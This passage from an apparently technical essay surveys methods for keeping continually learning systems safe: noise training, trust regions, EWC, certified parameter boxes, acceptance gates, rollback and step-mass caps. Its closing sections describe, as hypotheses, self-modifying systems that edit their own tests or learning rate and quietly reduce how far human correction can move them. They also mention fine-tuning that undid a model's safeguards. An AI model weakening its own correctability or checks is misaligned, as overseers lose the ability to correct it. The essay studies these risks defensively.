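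Recent designs also tend to give adaptation a smaller role. Dydek and colleagues add an adaptive part to a conventional controller and keep that part from learning from errors that arise only because a control surface has reached its limit. NASA took a similar approach with its Space Launch System rocket. VanZwieten (2017) reports that adaptation made the rocket's controller more robust in test cases without harming its performance under the conditions it was designed for. NASA tested the controller on an F/A-18 jet that imitated the rocket over more than 100 simulated trajectories.

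### What carries over to neural networks

The switching problem arises only if a state carries over from one moment to the next, as it does in training and in an agent that acts on its own earlier outputs. A language model that answers separate questions carries no state between them, so each answer depends only on the question and the weights at that moment.

Gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, can converge on each of two kinds of training data alone but diverge when they alternate. Suppose a single weight has its best value at 0 for both kinds, but the loss has a curvature of 0.9 for one and 2.9 for the other. With a learning rate of 1 and momentum of 0.9, training on either kind alone converges. If the two kinds alternate at every step, the error grows about 2.5-fold every two steps. Without momentum, this cannot happen with a single weight,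 because every step that is stable on its own brings the weight closer to 0.

Persistent excitation is impossible in many networks, however varied the data. In the two-weight model at (1, 1), a small change in the weights changes the output in proportion to the change in w₁ + w₂, whatever the input x, so no input gives information about the direction (1, −1). The same is true of other changes that leave a network's function intact, such as the rotations in transformers. Drift in these directions is harmless at first, but it can turn a good learning rate into a bad one, as it does when the weights move from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1).

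The standard proofs also assume that the error depends linearly on the parameters, which makes the set of right values convex. The good strip of the two-weight model is not convex, so projection could confine the weights only to a small part of it. When the right output is 1 and the tolerance is 0.1, a disc of radius 0.06 around (1, 1) lies inside the good region. If the right output rises to 1.2, the whole disc lies outside the good region, and projection would keep the weights in the disc.

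For a large model, nobody can specify a usefully large set of safe parameter values in advance. The knowledge editors AlphaEdit and BetaEdit come closest to projection, but their protection is approximate. The 2026 proof for BetaEdit concerns how far the weights move and doesn't establish that the model continues to behave well.

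## Keeping a changing system inside the good region

Developers can train a system towards a wider part of its good region, limit how far each update moves it, prove that a set of parameters is safe, or test every new version and undo the bad ones. Each method fails in a different way, and all assume that the system cannot weaken the safeguard.

### Training for a wider region

The most direct way to make weights tolerate noise is to train them with noise. At each step, the software adds random noise to the weights, computes the gradient there and applies it to the weights without the noise. In the two-weight model, the average squared error under independent noise of standard deviation σ is exactly

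(w₁w₂ − 1)² + σ²(w₁² + w₂²) + σ⁴

With σ = 0.1, the average error is 0.02 at (1, 1) and 1.00 at (10, 0.1), although neither point has any error without noise. Training to minimise this average therefore moves the weights along the strip towards its widest part. Too much noise ruins the model, because the average error is lowest where the output is 1 − σ². This output is 0.99 for σ = 0.1, but 0.75 for σ = 0.5 and 0 for σ = 1.

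Chen and colleagues trained their small GPT-2-type model in this way, using σ = 0.01, and then fine-tuned it on Alpaca without noise. Its loss fell more slowly than in ordinary training at first, but the gap narrowed later. After fine-tuning, it had forgotten less than the ordinary version and less than versions trained with random rescaling or with sharpness-aware minimisation, which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020. Sharpness-aware minimisation moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss most, instead of a random direction, and uses the gradient at that point. Each step therefore needs two gradient calculations instead of one.

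Chen and colleagues explain the benefit by splitting the damage from fine-tuning into two parts: the score lost when noise is added to the original model, and the further loss between the noisy original and the noisy fine-tuned model. Noise training directly reduces the first part. Their smoothing theorem limits the second, but only for parameter changes much smaller than those in ordinary fine-tuning. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the reduced forgetting, which is an experimental result from one small model.

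Weight averaging needs no extra gradient calculations. Late in training, gradient descent often swings between the sides of a low-loss valley, so the average of several recent sets of weights lies nearer the middle. In the two-weight model, (1.05, 1.05) gives an output of 1.10 and (0.95, 0.95) gives 0.90, but averaging the weights gives (1, 1), whose output is exactly 1. In *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) found that weight averaging improved image classifiers. In *Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-Shot Models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) averaged a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, which made it more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of image.

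Averaging fails if the good region curves between the points, as it does between (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). It also lags behind a region that moves. For the control setting whose best value moves by 0.002 per step, suppose each tuning has an independent random error of about 0.02. Averaging the last five settings reduces the random error to 0.009 and adds a lag of 0.004. Averaging the last 25 reduces it to 0.004, but the lag grows to 0.024, which is more than the original random error.

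### Limiting how far an update moves

A trust region limits how much one update may change a system's behaviour. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) chooses the update that most improves an agent's expected reward while keeping the average KL divergence between the agent's old and new choices below a limit δ. If the two-weight model predicts a normal distribution with its output as the mean and a variance of 1, the divergence is half the squared change in output, so δ = 0.005 allows a change of 0.1.

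Ten such updates in the same direction can still change the output by 1. Limiting how far each update moves from the previous version controls the speed of drift but not the total. Limiting the distance from a fixed reference controls the total, but it also stops the system from following a good region that moves away from the reference.

Small differences per action also compound when an agent acts many times. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) discusses SPoRt, a method that caps the new agent's probability of choosing any action at α times the old agent's. A sequence of T actions can then become at most α^T times as likely. If α is 1.1 and the old agent breaks a safety rule once in a million episodes, the bound for the new agent is about 1.4% for episodes of 100 actions. For episodes of 145 actions or more, the bound reaches 100% and so guarantees nothing.

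Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), from *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017), limits each weight according to how much the old tasks depend on it. While the model learns a new task, it minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old tasks, Fᵢ is its entry on the diagonal of the Fisher matrix for those tasks, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

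Suppose a model has two weights, both at 0 after the old task, whose loss is steep in the first (F₁ = 100) and nearly flat in the second (F₂ = 0.01). The new task has the loss ½(θ₁ − 1)² + ½(θ₂ − 1)², so it pulls both weights towards 1 equally hard. With λ = 1, each weight settles at 1/(1 + Fᵢ):

| Weight | Final value, no penalty | Final value, EWC | Rise in old loss, no penalty | Rise in old loss, EWC |
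|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ (steep) | 1 | 0.01 | 50 | 0.005 |
| θ₂ (flat) | 1 | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The second weight learns almost everything the new task asks of it, and the first hardly moves.

However, a strong enough pull overrides the penalty. If the new task pulls on θ₁ a thousand times harder, that weight settles at 0.91 and the old loss rises by 41. EWC can also miss damage entirely, because it measures importance only at the old weights. Take the four-weight model with output a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ at (1, 1, 0, 0). Changing a₂ or b₂ alone doesn't change the output, so both have a Fisher value of zero. Training can then raise both to 1 without penalty, which doubles the output.

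Gradient projection changes the update instead of the loss. If g is the gradient for the new task and g_old the gradient of something to preserve, the system uses

g − (g · g_old / ‖g_old‖²) g_old

At (1, 1) in the two-weight model, an update of (0.1, 0) would raise the output from 1 to 1.1. Removing the part of the update that changes the output leaves (0.05, −0.05), which keeps the output close to 1, at 0.9975. AlphaEdit and functionally invariant paths use the same principle. This protects the output only when steps are small, and each new task leaves fewer directions in which the weights can move without affecting earlier tasks.

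Replaying stored examples works better than EWC in curved regions, because it lets the weights move anywhere that preserves the old answers. If a case makes up one in 10,000 of the old tasks, a random sample of 1,000 examples has a 90% chance of missing it, so examples of rare behaviour need to be chosen deliberately. Replay also preserves answers that have become wrong. If the right output changes from 1 to 2 and half the training examples still show the old answer, the two-weight model settles at 1.5. The stored examples therefore need to be updated whenever the right answers change.

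### Certified regions of parameter space

None of these methods guarantees that an updated model still works. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) look for a connected region around the current weights in which every model provably meets a specification, such as at least 90% accuracy on an old task. Any training method can then produce an update, and the software moves the updated weights back into the region if they fall outside it.

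Finding the largest region of any shape in which every model meets the specification is intractable, so researchers mostly use boxes, in which each weight has its own lower and upper limit. They check a box with interval bound propagation, which uses the weight ranges to calculate the range of every signal in the first layer, then continues layer by layer to the output. In the two-weight model, a box around (1, 1) in which each weight can vary by up to 0.048 in either direction gives outputs between 0.906 and 1.098, so every model in it meets a tolerance of 0.1. An optimiser then widens the box as far as the specification allows.

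Checking a box takes at most about four times as much computation as running the model once, but the bounds are conservative for several reasons:

- Intervals ignore how signals depend on each other. If a signal h lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and two later units both copy it, the difference between them is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Later layers can enlarge this false uncertainty. If each one doubles it, ten layers turn a range of width 0.4 into one of width 410.
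- The bound takes the worst weights separately for every example. If one model in the box fails example A and another fails example B, the bound counts both failures, even if no single model fails both.
- A box fits a curved or slanted region badly. The point (1.25, 0.8) gives an output of exactly 1, but no safe box can contain both it and (1, 1), because the box would also contain (1.25, 1).
- The test examples are only a sample. With 1,000 of them, Hoeffding's inequality requires a margin of 4.8 percentage points for 99% confidence, so certifying 90% accuracy takes a certified 94.8% on the sample. The calculation also requires that those examples played no part in choosing the box.

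Errors in the bounds grow with depth, so the early layers of a deep network get very narrow ranges and are effectively frozen. The largest network that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified as a whole was an image classifier with two eight-channel convolutional layers and one dense layer. For ResNet18, a larger image network, they certified only the classifier at the end. In their experiments with language models, they kept the models fixed and certified a single linear layer that classified the models' outputs for hate speech or sentiment. Such a layer has a few thousand weights, compared with billions in the language model.

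The largest box is not always the most useful, because the optimiser tended to widen the ranges of weights that hardly affect the output, while the ranges of weights needed for the next task stayed narrow. In one test on handwritten digits, accuracy on the second task was 20% inside an ordinary certified box. It rose to 73% when the researchers used a sample of the second task to choose which weights should have wider ranges. When the next task isn't known in advance, no such sample is available, and their best result without one was 39%.

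A model that learns a series of tasks must stay in the overlap of all their boxes, which shrinks as tasks are added and may disappear. If the system keeps some old examples, it can instead compute a new box around its current weights that still protects the old tasks. A chain of such boxes can follow a curved region. In the two-weight model, 15 boxes, each centred on a point in the previous one, are enough to go from (1, 1) to (2, 0.5) with a guarantee at every step. In the experiments, storing 15,000 examples raised accuracy considerably on the harder series of digit tasks.

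Anisimov and colleagues applied the method to agents in small grid worlds. Someone must first list every situation in which an action could lead directly to danger, and mark the unsafe actions. In a situation with M safe actions, an agent that takes its most probable action will choose safely if the safe actions have a combined probability above M/(1 + M). At least one safe action then has a probability above 1/(1 + M), while all the unsafe actions together have less. This condition is also stricter than necessary. With one safe and four unsafe actions, it requires a probability above 0.5 for the safe one, although 0.25 would suffice if each unsafe action had 0.1875.

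In one experiment, agents learned to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, and then trained on a second lake with holes in other places. All of them learned the second lake. The table shows how ten agents per method then did on the first:

| Method | Avoided the holes | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| EWC | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Certified box | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

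The guarantee covers only the behaviour in the specification. In a second game, agents had to collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones. The certified agents never chose a poisoned apple in the old layout, but their score there fell from 1.96 to 0.91, exactly as it did for unprotected agents. The unprotected agents also avoided the poisoned apples on the routes they took, so certification made a difference only in situations they did not reach.

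The method worked on lakes of up to 8 × 8 squares, though at that size performance on the second task dropped modestly. It requires a finite list of situations, which rules out most robots and language models. Anisimov and colleagues leave to future work how large the certified regions are and how their size depends on the network's design.

### Acceptance tests and reused data

For models too large to certify, developers can test each candidate before it replaces the current version. But a system that tries many candidates on the same test will eventually find one that passes by luck. With 1,000 questions and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 1.3 percentage points. If 100 candidates are all equally good and their errors are independent, the highest scorer will appear about three points better than it is.

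Wang and colleagues, whose formal model of self-improving agents appeared earlier, propose a "Two-Gate" rule to prevent this. A candidate must improve the measured error by more than 2ε + τ, and it must belong to a family of models whose capacity is at most K. Capacity here is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. The value ε is large enough that, with high probability, the measured error of every model in the family is within ε of its true error:

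ε ≈ √((K + log(1/δ)) / n)

up to a constant factor, where n is the number of test examples and δ the accepted chance of failure. In the worst case, the test makes the new model look better by ε and the old one look worse by ε. Requiring an improvement of 2ε + τ thus ensures a real improvement of at least τ.

The same test can then be used on any number of candidates, because the bound covers the whole family at once. Wang and colleagues require the family and the thresholds to be fixed before anyone sees the test data. If the system adjusts either in response to the results, it needs new data or a special procedure for reusing the old data.

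For a large network, the rule requires an impossibly large amount of data. If K is seven billion, about one unit of capacity per weight, and the constant factor is 1, an ε of 0.01 requires 70 trillion test examples. The theorem also assumes that all data come from one unchanging distribution, so it does not apply when the good region moves. Under a fixed distribution, improvement must eventually stop. If a system starts with 20% error, the best member of its family has 5%, and τ is one percentage point, the system can pass the gate at most 15 times.

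In practice, developers can use smaller safeguards, such as limiting the number of attempts, keeping some test questions away from the system until a final check, and replacing questions regularly. New questions also let developers detect when knowledge has changed, which they cannot do with an old test.

### Rollback and resets

A saved copy lets a system undo an update that passed its tests but turned out to be harmful. How many copies it needs depends on how quickly it detects faults. If each periodic test misses a fault half the time, there is a 12.5% chance that three tests in a row miss it. It takes seven tests to bring this chance below 1%, so the system needs copies that go back at least seven tests.

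A rollback restores only what the saved copy contains. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, note that restoring a robot's software doesn't repair an object the robot has damaged, and that grippers wear and calibration drifts after the copy is made. The old settings may therefore no longer suit the machine. They also warn that a mistaken success detector can reinforce a faulty action, in which case nothing would trigger a rollback.

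Scheduled resets need no fault detector. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested them in *RDumb*, a study of image classifiers that adjust their weights to unlabelled pictures while in use. This can help when image quality changes, for example because of fog or blur. Over a long stream of changing pictures, all but one of the leading methods, including some designed to prevent collapse, eventually did worse than a model that never adapted. Letting the model adapt but returning it to its original weights every 1,000 steps matched or beat all of these methods. In *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, Hoang, Vo and Do (2024) instead monitor how far the model has diverged and adjust the adaptation accordingly.

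Resets worked in these tests because the original weights remained a reasonable starting point. The pictures looked different, but the objects in them kept the same names. A system that stores new facts in its weights would lose those facts at each reset and have to relearn them from a separate record.

A partial reset can restore the ability to learn while preserving present behaviour. To counter loss of plasticity, Dohare and colleagues gave a few little-used units new random incoming weights and set their outgoing weights to zero, so the units didn't affect the output at first. The four-weight model got stuck at (1, 1, 0, 0) when the right output changed to −1, because both spare weights had zero slope. Resetting a₂ to 0.5 would leave the output unchanged but give b₂ a nonzero slope, so training could use the second pair to reach −1.

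### A cap on total step size

Wang and colleagues also prove that a system can limit overfitting by capping the sum of its learning rates over all steps, which they call the step-mass:

M = η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T

The generalization gap is the difference between a model's average loss on new data and its loss on the training data. With m training examples, the expected gap is at most

(2LG/m) M e^(βM)

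L limits how fast the loss can change as the weights move, G limits the length of the gradient, and β limits how fast the gradient can change.

The proof compares two training runs whose data differ in a single example. Each step has a 1/m chance of using this example, and if it does, it can move the two sets of weights apart by up to 2Gη. Every later step can multiply the distance by up to e^(βη). If the runs still end close together, no single example had much influence, so the model cannot have overfitted much.

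With L, G and β all equal to 1 and 10,000 training examples, the bound grows quickly:

| Step-mass M | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the expected gap | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.15 | 44 |

If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the last value guarantees nothing.

The theorem applies only if the loss is bounded and smooth, each step uses a training example chosen uniformly at random, and the choice of learning rates does not depend sensitively on the training data. A system that adjusts its learning rate in response to its own training results can easily violate the last condition, so the theorem excludes many of the systems for which it would be most useful.

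A small gap also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because a system that never learns has no gap, however badly it performs. Nor does the theorem cover forgetting. The cap does limit drift, though. If no gradient is longer than G, the weights can move at most GM from their starting point, so if the safe radius r is known, keeping M below r/G keeps them inside it. But a cap on the system's whole life would eventually end its learning. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a cap of 1, learning would stop after 1,000 steps.

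### When the system can change its own safeguards

A system that can edit its learning rate can raise it above the cap, and one that can edit its tests can make them easier. Wang and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the gate stays fixed or every change to it preserves the same capacity limit, a condition they call "gate integrity". They acknowledge that the second option leads to a regress, because something must check each change to the gate, and they don't claim to have solved it.

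Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, extend this into a general argument about safety:

1. Present safety tests examine how a system behaves now.
2. A self-modifying system can change what it can represent, how strongly it responds to new evidence, and which changes to itself it accepts.
3. Such a change can leave present behaviour almost the same but make later corrections less effective.
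4. A system that pursues a measured goal may have a reason to make such changes, if corrections tend to lower its score.
5. Safety therefore also requires that the system remain "teachable", meaning that people can still correct it after any change it is allowed to make.

To illustrate the third step, suppose a system's task reward pulls a parameter θ towards 1, while human correction pulls it towards 0 with relative strength c. θ then settles at 1/(1 + c). With c = 1, correction moves θ from 1 to 0.5. If the system has reduced c to 0.01, the same correction moves θ only to 0.99. Before correction begins, θ is 1 in both cases, so tests of present behaviour give the same results for both.

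The experiment gives only weak support. Wang and colleagues trained small classifiers on artificial data, stopping some at a step-mass of 2.40 and letting others continue to 5.76. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 91.7% and 91.5%, but the generalization gap rose from 0.030 to 0.058. The same corrective training then improved accuracy on new correction examples by 0.50 percentage points in the first group and 0.44 in the second. These differences between the groups are smaller than the reported variation, which was about 0.035 for the gap and 0.35 percentage points for the improvement. The classifiers in the second group also only trained for longer and did not modify themselves. Wang and colleagues describe the study as a toy illustration, not as validation for large systems.

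A sceptic could reply that developers can keep the learning rule, the tests and the monitors outside the system's reach, which would make loss of plasticity an ordinary engineering problem. Wang and colleagues largely accept this. They treat methods for preserving plasticity as ordinary continual learning as long as someone outside the system specifies them, and they recommend external approval, protected monitors, hardware limits and logs that the system cannot alter. So the disagreement is mainly about whether these controls can stay separate from the system over time.

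For present systems, the separation is a sound default. The program that trains a model can run under an account that the model cannot access, and a person can approve changes to that program. But protecting a safeguard's code does not protect the information it relies on. SEAL leaves the learning rule fixed but still influences what the model learns, because it writes its own training data. An agent can also tailor its changes to a fixed test without altering the test, as the 100 lucky candidates show. The outside part therefore needs its own source of data, and someone has to replace the test questions.

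### Resisting drift without resisting correction

Limits on updates can make bad behaviour harder to correct, as wide regions can. In the EWC example, the penalty would hold the steep weight in place even if that weight supported a behaviour that later proved harmful. A certified box has the same problem if its specification turns out to be wrong, because the box may contain no model with the behaviour people now want.

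Wang and colleagues suggest setting aside a "plasticity reserve", such as a small trainable module that ordinary learning cannot use and only approved corrections can change, so that drift and correction depend on different weights. The system loses some performance because it cannot use the reserve for its normal tasks. Wang and colleagues compare this tradeoff to keeping a safe braking distance.

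The reserve must still be able to change the behaviour in question, and whoever controls the reserve can misuse it. Retraining GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples was enough to undo its safeguards. A system that accepts every correction would be fully teachable but unsafe. Correctability therefore also depends on who may authorise a correction and how the system verifies that authority, neither of which can be inferred from the shape of a good region.

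Wang and colleagues also argue that feedback becomes ineffective once a system's capacity is too large for the number of corrective examples, because the system can then treat each correction as an isolated exception. This can happen, but large networks often generalise from few examples. In OpenAI's experiments on narrow harmful training, a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour. The capacity theorem shows when learning can be guaranteed for every possible data distribution, but learning may still succeed on real data without that guarantee.

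It is therefore better to measure correctability directly. Wang and colleagues propose giving the system a fixed set of corrections and measuring how much its behaviour changes, including on cases the corrections did not cover. Before accepting a self-modification, developers could run this test on a modified copy and reject the change if the copy needs many more examples to correct than the previous version did. The corrections should vary between tests, because otherwise a system could remain easy to correct only on the familiar ones.
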